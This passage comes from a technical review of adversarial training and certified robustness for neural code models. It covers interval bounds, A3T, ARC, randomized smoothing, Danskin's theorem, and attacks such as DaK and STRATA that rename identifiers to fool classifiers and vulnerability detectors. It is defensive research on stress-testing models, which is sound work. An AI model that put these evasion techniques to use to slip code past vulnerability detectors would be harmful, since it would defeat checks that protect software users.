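The three losses are 1, 1 and 3, so the true maximum is 3. The ranges, 0 to 3 for $e_1$ and 0 to 2 for $e_2$, form a box. The loss at its corner (3,2) is 4, although no token is there, so the box gives an upper bound of 4, which is valid but too high.

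One remedy is to compute the first layer's output for each token before forming the ranges. In this example the layer gives 1, 1 and 3, so the upper bound is exactly 3. Later layers can still loosen the bound, because interval arithmetic doesn't track which numbers depend on the same choice. If e lies between 0 and 3, interval arithmetic gives e − e the range [−3, 3], although the answer is always 0.

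A simple box also does not account for the attacker's budget. If changing any one of five sites raises a score by 1, and the attacker may change only one site, the score can rise by at most 1, but the box allows an increase of 5.

In recurrent networks, errors can build up from one token to the next. *STR-Cert* (2024) certifies networks that read text in images. As the allowed change grew, the share of images it could certify fell faster for networks with an LSTM than for a vision transformer, which predicts all characters in parallel.

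Training can make up for some of this. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) trained an LSTM to decide whether a sequence began and ended with the same word, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any other in the vocabulary. Interval bounds certified the correct answer for all 1,000 test sequences. But the sequences had at most ten words, making them much shorter than most programs, and the network first needed several epochs of ordinary training.

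### Searching some edits and bounding the rest

Interval bounds suit renaming better than insertion, because an insertion shifts everything that follows. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, divide the work accordingly. In their method, A3T, a user lists the allowed transformations, says how often each may apply, and assigns each one to a search or to a bound. For each training example, A3T then takes these steps:

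1. Search the first group of transformations and keep the most damaging strings.
2. For each of these strings, construct a region that contains everything the second group could turn it into.
3. Compute an upper bound on the loss in each region and train on the highest one.

For code, this could mean trying print statements one by one and bounding all the renamings of each result. The final number may be lower than the true worst case if the search misses a damaging insertion, or higher if the region used to bound the renamings is loose. It is an upper bound only if the search keeps every possible insertion.

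The region takes the budget into account. Let x be the original string in embedded form, and let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the strings that differ from it by one change. If the budget is δ changes, the region is the smallest convex one that contains x and all the points

$$v_i = x + \delta\,(x_i - x).$$

A string with exactly δ changes is the average of δ of these points, so it lies inside the region. For example, suppose two sites can each change from 0 to 1 and δ = 2. The corners are (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2), and the string with both changes, (1,1), is halfway between the last two. For `foo`, 75,000 single changes would be enough to describe the region for any budget. The construction needs a first layer that is linear apart from a constant, so A3T doesn't work on recurrent networks.

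The experiments used text, not code. In one, an attacker could delete two common words such as "the", duplicate two words and replace two with synonyms. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni tested every variant of film reviews from the SST2 dataset. The network classified all variants correctly for 42.4% of reviews after ordinary training, 51.0% after training against HotFlip, and 59.8% after A3T with an exhaustive search in its first step. Accuracy on unmodified reviews was 82.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with A3T.

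When the attacker could swap two neighbouring letters and mistype one, using bounds for every transformation reduced accuracy on unmodified reviews from 77.0% to 58.8%, while A3T with exhaustive search reduced it to 70.2%.

The paper also says that bounding everything made the network much less robust than A3T did, but its figures don't support that. Bounding everything scored 47.0% and A3T with HotFlip scored 35.2%. The table gives 48.7% for A3T with exhaustive search, but the gain printed beside it and the averages in the text both fit 38.7%, so 48.7% is probably a misprint.

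### Bounds for LSTMs

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, extend the approach to recurrent networks with a method called ARC. It reads the input from left to right and keeps a separate box of possible states for each number of changes made so far. If the attacker can only replace tokens, the rule is

$$H_{c,j} = \mathrm{LSTM}(x_j,\, H_{c,j-1}) \;\sqcup\; \mathrm{LSTM}(R_j,\, H_{c-1,j-1}).$$

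The box $H_{c,j}$ contains every state the network could be in after j tokens, c of which have changed. $R_j$ is a box around the possible replacements for token j. The symbol ⊔ joins two boxes into the smallest box that contains both, so joining [1, 2] and [10, 12] gives [1, 12]. The rule has two parts because either all c changes came before token j, which stays the same, or c − 1 came before it and token j also changes.

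In the example with five sites and a budget of one, each change raises the score by 1. ARC computes a score of 0 for no changes and 1 for one change, so its bound is exactly 1 instead of 5. For a fixed budget, ARC's computation grows linearly with the length of the input.

The tests again used film reviews. The next table shows an LSTM on SST2 when the attacker may delete up to two common words and replace up to two words with synonyms. The last three columns give the percentage of reviews on which the network withstands HotFlip, withstands every variant, and has a proof from ARC that it does so:

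| Training | Accuracy | Withstands HotFlip | Withstands all | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 71.9 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| Against HotFlip | 84.0 | 78.7 | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| With ARC | 82.5 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 72.5 |

The bound is nearly useless for the ordinary network, since it certifies only 4.6% of reviews as robust, although 68.9% are. Training on the upper bound makes the network both more robust and easier to certify. A BiLSTM trained with ARC gives similar results, with 70.9% of reviews certified and 77.5% robust.

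Tighter bounds exist but take longer to compute. POPQORN, an earlier method, bounds the products in the gates with planes instead of boxes. On 100 reviews with up to three synonyms each, it certified 28% of the reviews for an ordinary network, compared with ARC's 5%. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per review, while ARC took 0.17 seconds.

The gap also widens as the attacker gets more freedom. With up to five duplicated words and five synonyms, a review could have about 10^10 variants. ARC certified 41.7% of the reviews, while the network withstood HotFlip on 67.6%. Trying every variant was no longer feasible, so the true share of reviews on which the network is robust is only known to be between these two figures.

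ARC's transformations replace neighbouring words, so they are poorly suited to renaming a variable, whose occurrences may be far apart. Once ARC has joined the states for all the new names of `b` at position 3, the joined state doesn't record which name was chosen, so ARC can't require the same name at position 9. It could treat the two occurrences as separate sites, as long as the budget allowed for both. A certificate would then cover every valid renaming, but it would be harder to obtain because it would also have to cover broken programs with only one occurrence renamed.

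### Trying every variant

When Bielik and Vechev's reduced graph leaves only a few names that matter, trying every combination takes little time. At code2seq's 18 milliseconds per run, the 1,331 combinations left in the six-node example would take 24 seconds.

With a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, however, testing every combination of replacements for two names takes 47 days, and for three names about 1,900 years. If each of three names has only 30 natural-sounding alternatives, as in ALERT, testing takes nine minutes, but the result is exact only for those alternatives.

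If the network replaces every name outside its fixed vocabulary with the same "unknown" token, one run covers all of those names, so a finite test can cover infinitely many names. This doesn't help when the network splits names into subtokens, because a name can then be any sequence of them.

Structural edits are harder to enumerate, and examples from text show how the number of variants can grow. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni count at most 68,002 variants of a 56-word sentence with up to four words deleted and two replaced by synonyms. A 300-character text with up to four characters deleted and one mistyped has over 20 billion variants.

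### Certificates for code models

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over a network's predictions on noisy copies of an input, which avoids computing bounds inside the network. Its guarantee is statistical and applies to the vote, not to the network itself. Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) adapt it to sequences by deleting parts of the input at random. They certify the result against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and name source code as a type of input that had received little attention. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) also measures attacks by edit count. This measure is awkward for code, because if each edit affects one token, renaming a variable that occurs ten times counts as ten edits.

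In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) count changed identifiers instead. They describe their work as the first to establish certified robustness for code models. Their system, ENBECOME, makes 100 copies of a program. In each copy, it picks 90% of the identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes some of their characters. The model classifies every copy, and ENBECOME returns the most common answer. The method doesn't require retraining or access to the model's weights.

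The main experiments use CodeBERT. For defect detection, voting reduced the average success rate of the MHM, ALERT and CODA attacks from 42.43% to 9.74%. Accuracy rose from 61.86% to 62.15%, although the abstract reports a drop. Each prediction took 0.724 seconds, compared with 0.010 to 0.016 seconds for models made robust by training.

ENBECOME also reports a certified radius, the number of identifiers an attacker can rename without changing the vote. The radius averaged 1.63 out of 6.55 identifiers for defect detection and 2.39 out of 8.20 for clone detection. The proof these figures depend on has two problems.

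First, the proof assumes that each copy hides the names it alters. If a copy hides every name the attacker changed, the original and attacked programs look the same to the model. But ENBECOME edits only some of the characters in a name. If an attacker renames `a` to `datetime`, a copy may contain `datetme`, which still reveals most of the name the attacker chose.

The other problem is in the formula. Let g be the share of copies that the model classifies correctly, and let β be the probability that a copy still shows at least one changed name. Han and colleagues certify the program if g − βg is above 0.5, after allowing for sampling error. The formula treats a correct answer and a visible changed name as independent events, but an attacker can choose to change the names that the model relies on.

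For example, suppose a program has 20 identifiers, each copy shows only one of them, and the model is right for 16 of the 20. With seven changed names, β is 7/20 and the formula gives 0.8 − 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.52, so it certifies the program. But if all seven are among the 16 helpful names, the model may be right for only nine of the 20, or 45%, and the vote can be wrong. A safe formula subtracts β itself, which gives 0.45 for seven changes and certifies at most five changes.

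## What an inexact search does to the trained model

Proofs about code models are still rare, and most adversarial training relies on searches that can miss the worst variant of a program. When a search misses it, the network trains on a less damaging one. Whether this matters depends on how lowering the loss on one variant affects the loss on the others.

### Danskin's theorem

The outer step of adversarial training needs the gradient of a maximum. Suppose a program has N allowed variants, and let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on variant i when the network has parameters θ. The worst-case loss is

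$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{1 \le i \le N} L_i(\theta).$$

A theorem that Danskin published in 1967 gives its rate of change. Let A(θ) be the set of variants that tie for the highest loss. If the parameters move in the direction d, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

$$\varphi'(\theta; d) = \max_{i \in A(\theta)} \nabla L_i(\theta) \cdot d.$$

If the set of variants is finite, a variant with a strictly lower loss can't overtake the worst ones during a small enough step, so only the variants tied for the highest loss enter the formula. If a single variant i* is the worst, the formula reduces to $\nabla\varphi = \nabla L_{i^*}$. Training can therefore find the worst variant, hold it fixed and compute an ordinary gradient.

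The theorem suits programs because the variants don't have to resemble one another. However, it requires the loss on each variant to be differentiable in the parameters, which fails at some points for networks with ReLU units. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version for such networks, but it still requires an optimal solution to the inner problem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the search is inexact. Adversarial training still tends to work in practice, at least against the kind of change used in training.

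### A step that makes the worst case worse

A network with a single parameter w is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose a program has two variants, A and B, with losses

$$L_A = (w-1)^2, \qquad L_B = 1.2\,(w+1)^2.$$

At w = 0 the losses are 1 and 1.2, so B is the worst variant. The gradients are −2 for A and 2.4 for B, which means that the two variants pull w in opposite directions. With a step size of 0.02, one update has these effects:

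| Variant used for the update | New w | Loss on A | Loss on B | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.048 | 1.098 | 1.088 | 1.10 |
| A | 0.040 | 0.922 | 1.298 | 1.30 |

Training on B lowers the worst loss from 1.20 to about 1.10. If the search returns A instead, it misses the maximum by only 0.2, but training on A raises the worst loss to about 1.30.

If the search keeps returning A, w eventually reaches 1, where the loss on A and its gradient are both 0. Training then stops, although the loss on B is 4.8. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns of this case, in which a wrong inner solution produces a zero direction. Someone who saw only the training losses would think the network was perfect.

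Mądry and colleagues offer a partial defence of incomplete searches. If a search finds the worst adversarial example within some smaller set of changes, the gradient at that example gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss over that set. In the toy example, the smaller set contains only A, and the loss on A does fall, but the loss on B need not. For images, Mądry and colleagues restarted their search many times and always reached similar losses, so there was little sign that it had missed a much worse example. There is no comparable evidence for programs.

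An inexact search can also do nearly as well as an exact one. If $g$ is the gradient for the variant the search finds and $g^*$ is the gradient for the worst one, a small step of size η changes the worst loss by about $-\eta\, g \cdot g^*$, so the step lowers the worst loss whenever $g \cdot g^*$ is positive. Suppose a third variant, C, has a loss of 0.9(w + 1)², which is 0.9 at w = 0. C is the least damaging of the three, but its gradient of 1.8 has the same sign as B's. Training on C moves w to −0.036 and lowers the worst loss to about 1.12, almost as low as training on B does.

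Finding variants that exploit the same weakness as the worst-case transformation therefore matters more than getting close to the maximum. Two misleading names for one variable probably exploit the same weakness, because the network can resist both by relying less on names. A misleading name and an inserted print statement may exploit different weaknesses.

The worst variant can also change during training. After the correct step in the table, A has a slightly higher loss than B. If training takes a second step on B without searching again, w falls to about −0.094 and the worst loss returns to 1.20, which undoes the first step's improvement. Ramakrishnan and colleagues face this risk because they refill the holes in their sketches only once every one or two epochs.

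### When several variants tie

Even an exact search can lead to a bad training step if two variants tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that a nonzero gradient at any worst variant gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. But according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Latorre and colleagues (2023) found that a step in that direction can make a network less robust, because lowering its sensitivity to one adversarial example may raise its sensitivity to another.

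Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and the two losses are 1 + 2a + b and 1 − 2a + b. At a = b = 0 both losses equal 1, and their gradients are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). A step of 0.1 against the first gradient moves the parameters to (−0.2, −0.1), where the first loss is 0.5 and the second is 1.3, so the worst loss has risen. A step of 0.1 against the average gradient, (0, 1), lowers both losses to 0.9.

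Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction, generalises this average. It takes a finite set of M adversarial examples and looks for non-negative weights, adding up to 1, for which the weighted sum of the M gradients gives the steepest descent. In the example, the best weights are one half each. The drawback is that the method needs a separate parameter gradient for every example in the set.

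Near ties cause the same problem as exact ties, because a real update has a finite size. If the second loss started at 0.95 instead of 1, the step against the first gradient would still raise the worst loss to 1.25. Training also tends to create near ties, because it lowers the highest loss until another variant's loss matches it. Bielik and Vechev reduce the problem somewhat by training on every sampled variant that causes a wrong answer. This combines several gradients, but their weights aren't chosen to guarantee descent.

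### An attack and a defence from 2023

In *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, Gao, Wang and Wang (2023) address the same gap between theory and practice for programs. Their main contribution to defence, in their view, is a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against semantics-preserving transformations, which motivates what they call a simple realisation of that training.

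*Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, describes the three components of their attack, DaK. The Destroyer applies semantics-preserving transformations to weaken the features that the network uses for its current prediction. The Finder collects programs for which the network predicts the label the attacker wants, and selects the features that most influence that prediction. The Merger then adds those features to the program under attack. For example, to make a network mistake a sorting function for a search function, DaK would disguise the signs of sorting and add features typical of search functions.

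Unlike the gradient step, this search takes features from other programs that already produce the wrong answer, so it can add a group of features that work together. But DaK is still a heuristic, and the most damaging variant may contain features that no program in the Finder's collection has. Even a sound theory of the outer step does not solve this problem, because Danskin's theorem assumes the worst variant has already been found.

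The experiments covered code2vec, a gated graph network and CodeBERT. DaK was more effective than DAMP and Imitator, an earlier attack that uses Monte Carlo tree search. The review reports this advantage for undefended networks, while Gao and colleagues claim it for defended ones as well. They also report that their training made every network more robust than competing defences did, against both existing attacks and DaK. The result against existing attacks is more informative, because designers may tune a defence to the attack they built.

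### How good the search has to be

Some experiments suggest that a weak maximiser is good enough. The networks that Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on single transformations also lost much less of their F1 under sequences of five transformations. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of models for code, describes a similar finding by Zhang and others, who periodically added adversarial examples to the training set. They found that training against weaker attacks that needed less computation was enough to defend against stronger ones.

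Srikant and colleagues conclude that their stronger search is better for training. The literature review also describes an attack by Chen and colleagues that transforms the tokens that contribute most to the prediction. In code summarisation, its success rate was on average 8% higher than that of Srikant and colleagues' smoothed alternating search, and training on its examples reduced attack success by an average of 21%. The training therefore helped, but without a network trained on a weaker attack for comparison, we can't tell whether the stronger search was necessary.

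The two sets of results are compatible. In Srikant and colleagues' one-site experiments, training against the weaker search gave about two-thirds as much protection as training against the stronger one.

The text experiments of Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni give a better view of the true worst case, because they tested every allowed variant. There, training against HotFlip gave about half of the improvement that A3T with exhaustive search did. (A3T also trains on upper bounds, so the better search may not deserve all the credit for the rest.)

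A weak search is thus a reasonable place to start when computation is scarce. Showing that it is enough requires a more thorough test. Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled only a few sequences per program, so their results can't rule out weaknesses that a better search would find.

### Why the training attack is a poor test

A network that withstands the attack used in its training may have become less sensitive to program changes, or the training may only have made the damaging changes harder to find.

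Overconfidence alone can make a gradient search miss the renamings that fool a network. Suppose a network with two labels gives the correct one a score 5 higher than the wrong one, so the loss is about 0.007. If training multiplies all the scores by 100, every answer stays the same, but the difference becomes 500 and the loss falls to about 10^−217. Single-precision arithmetic rounds both the loss and its gradient to zero. The gradient then gives no basis for preferring `world` to any other token, although the same renamings still fool the network.

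A query-based search that follows the model's confidence can fail too, because the confidence stays at 1 until the answer changes. The tester can avoid this by attacking the raw scores, or by dividing them by 100 before computing the loss.

Another check is to run an attack that doesn't use gradients. STRATA, by Springer and colleagues, renames variables using tokens that are very frequent or have long embedding vectors. For the most frequent tokens, the length of the vector grows with frequency, so an attacker can guess which tokens have a strong effect without computing a gradient. STRATA did better than the gradient attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. If a defended network withstands a gradient search but not STRATA, the defence probably works more by making the gradient search less effective than by making the network more robust.

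Reusing old adversarial programs creates a different problem. Duan and colleagues split each task's test set into two parts. They attack the programs in the first part and add the results to the training data, using the variant that came closest to succeeding when an attack fails. They then fine-tune the existing network, or continue its training, and test it on fixed sets of successful attacks on programs from the second part. Fine-tuning on Strike's examples improved robustness to several attacks on these fixed sets without a noticeable loss on unmodified programs.

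Keeping the two sets of programs apart prevents the network from memorising the test examples, but a fixed set of stored attacks doesn't let the attacker adapt. Suppose each of 100 programs has ten damaging variants, and the original attack found one of them. If fine-tuning repairs nine of each program's ten variants at random, about 90 of the 100 stored attacks will fail. A thorough new search would find the remaining variant of each program and succeed on all 100.

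The kinds of transformation used in training also matter. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) fine-tunes a detector of LLM-written code on examples from several attacks, including a new one called MIST, and tests it against each. Accuracy was generally highest when the training and test examples came from the same attack, although training on MIST's examples also improved resistance to other attacks.

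A fair test therefore runs a new search on the finished network, with a larger budget than in training and preferably a different method. It also includes transformation types that training left out. For the Java edits, this could mean inserting try-catch blocks only in the test. The test should combine the results of different attacks program by program. If two attacks each succeed on a different 20% of the programs, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 40%.

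### Fine-tuning large code models

Large language models still need a defence against semantics-preserving edits. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were substantially fragile when predicting a program's output after such edits. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the inner maximisation for these models as a hard combinatorial problem, as it is for smaller networks. Each attempt to solve it also takes more computation on a larger model.

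A common solution is to prepare the altered programs before fine-tuning. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls adversarial training through data augmentation the primary emerging defence against code transformations. Ordinary fine-tuning for three epochs computes three gradients per example. A search that needs 33 gradients, such as the less compute-intensive version of the smoothed search, would raise the total to 102 if it ran in every epoch, but only to 36 if it ran once at the start. However, searching only once means the network trains on variants that were the worst for its parameters before fine-tuning.

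*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) gives the clearest figures for fine-tuning on a perturbed dataset. Pass@1 is the percentage of tasks that a model solves at the first attempt, and relative degradation is the percentage of that score it loses when the input is perturbed:

| Fine-tuning data | Average Pass@1, unmodified | Average degradation | CodeLlama-7B Pass@1, unmodified | CodeLlama-7B degradation |
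|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 78.2 | 28.6 | 89.16 |
| Unperturbed | 30.9 | 12.8 | 37.9 | 17.41 |
| Perturbed | 29.9 | 8.2 | 37.5 | 12.00 |

Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning itself. For CodeLlama-7B, the percentages imply a Pass@1 on perturbed inputs of about 3 before fine-tuning, 31 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33 after fine-tuning on perturbed data. Ordinary fine-tuning thus adds 28 points, and the perturbations add less than 2 more. Comparing only with the original model would greatly overstate their benefit. The perturbations also lower performance on unmodified tasks by one point on average.

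After fine-tuning, CodeGen-2B solves slightly more perturbed tasks than unmodified ones, which suggests that these tests are far from the worst case. An exact search that could leave the program unchanged would never produce this result, because it would return the original whenever the perturbed version was easier.

Wang and colleagues use an attack to choose training examples for a code search model. They fine-tune the model to match each query with the correct code and to reject irrelevant code that the attack has altered to resemble a correct answer. After fine-tuning, both versions of the attack lowered the altered code's similarity to queries outside the training data, whereas they had raised it before. This is a strong result against the attack used in training, but it doesn't establish how the model would fare against a search designed to get around the new training.

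*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tested a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model against attacks optimised anew for it. The attacks still succeeded 96.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% before fine-tuning, and the model's detection rate on unmodified vulnerable code fell from 31.0% to 24.7%.

Other recent work trains on equivalent programs without targeting the worst one. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) introduces InvPT, which continues the pre-training of encoders, models that turn code into vectors for tasks such as clone detection. Its contrastive objective trains the encoder to give similar vectors to several transformed versions of the same program at once. It needs only code, not matching English descriptions. The resulting models are more robust on tasks that compare or classify code, and they do at least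 as well as before on unmodified programs.

*SemRep* (2026) trains a generative model explicitly on semantics-preserving transformations. This training is meant to help the model rewrite unfamiliar code into a more standard form before editing it, or recognise that two versions are equivalent. Its robustness test uses existing tools to alter documentation, syntax and formatting. This makes the test less dependent on the training transformations, though the two sets of syntax changes may overlap.

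Training on random equivalent programs can leave a model with a high loss on rare variants, as a version of the two-loss example shows. Suppose 99 of a program's 100 variants have the loss (w − 1)² and one has the loss 1.2(w + 1)². Training on all of them equally brings w to about 0.98, where the average loss is about 0.05 but the loss on the rare variant is 4.7. Random training can still help against rare variants when they share a weakness with the common ones, as C did with B.

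### Perturbing embeddings instead of programs

Training can avoid the discrete search by perturbing embeddings, as SPACE does. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* reports that SPACE improved both accuracy and robustness. The survey also describes a method by Zhou and colleagues that takes less compute. It replaces k randomly chosen identifiers in each training program with an "unknown" token and needs no gradient search.

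*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) compares CAT and CAPO, two methods that train language models on continuous attacks, with R2D2, which trains on discrete ones. CAT and CAPO balanced robustness and usefulness as well as R2D2 or better. The experiments used chat models with up to 7 billion parameters and concerned harmful requests rather than renamed variables, so they offer only indirect evidence for code.

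The indirect route, training against small moves of a token's embedding, works if flattening the loss around the token also lowers it at the tokens an attacker can use. To first order, moving an embedding by at most ε can raise the loss by up to ε‖g‖, where g is the gradient at the original token. Training against such moves therefore shrinks g. It also shrinks the estimate that HotFlip and the sketch method use to rank replacements, even if the actual loss after a replacement does not fall.

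Suppose the embeddings of `b` and `world` are the numbers 0 and 3, and after training the loss at an embedding e is (e/3)⁴. The gradient at `b` is then zero, and a perturbation of up to 0.5 raises the loss by less than 0.001, but renaming `b` to `world` raises it to 1. A gradient step from `b` would miss this renaming, while a search that runs the network on the renamed program would find it. The tests of SPACE against ALERT's real renamings are therefore more convincing than a test with the gradient step would have been.
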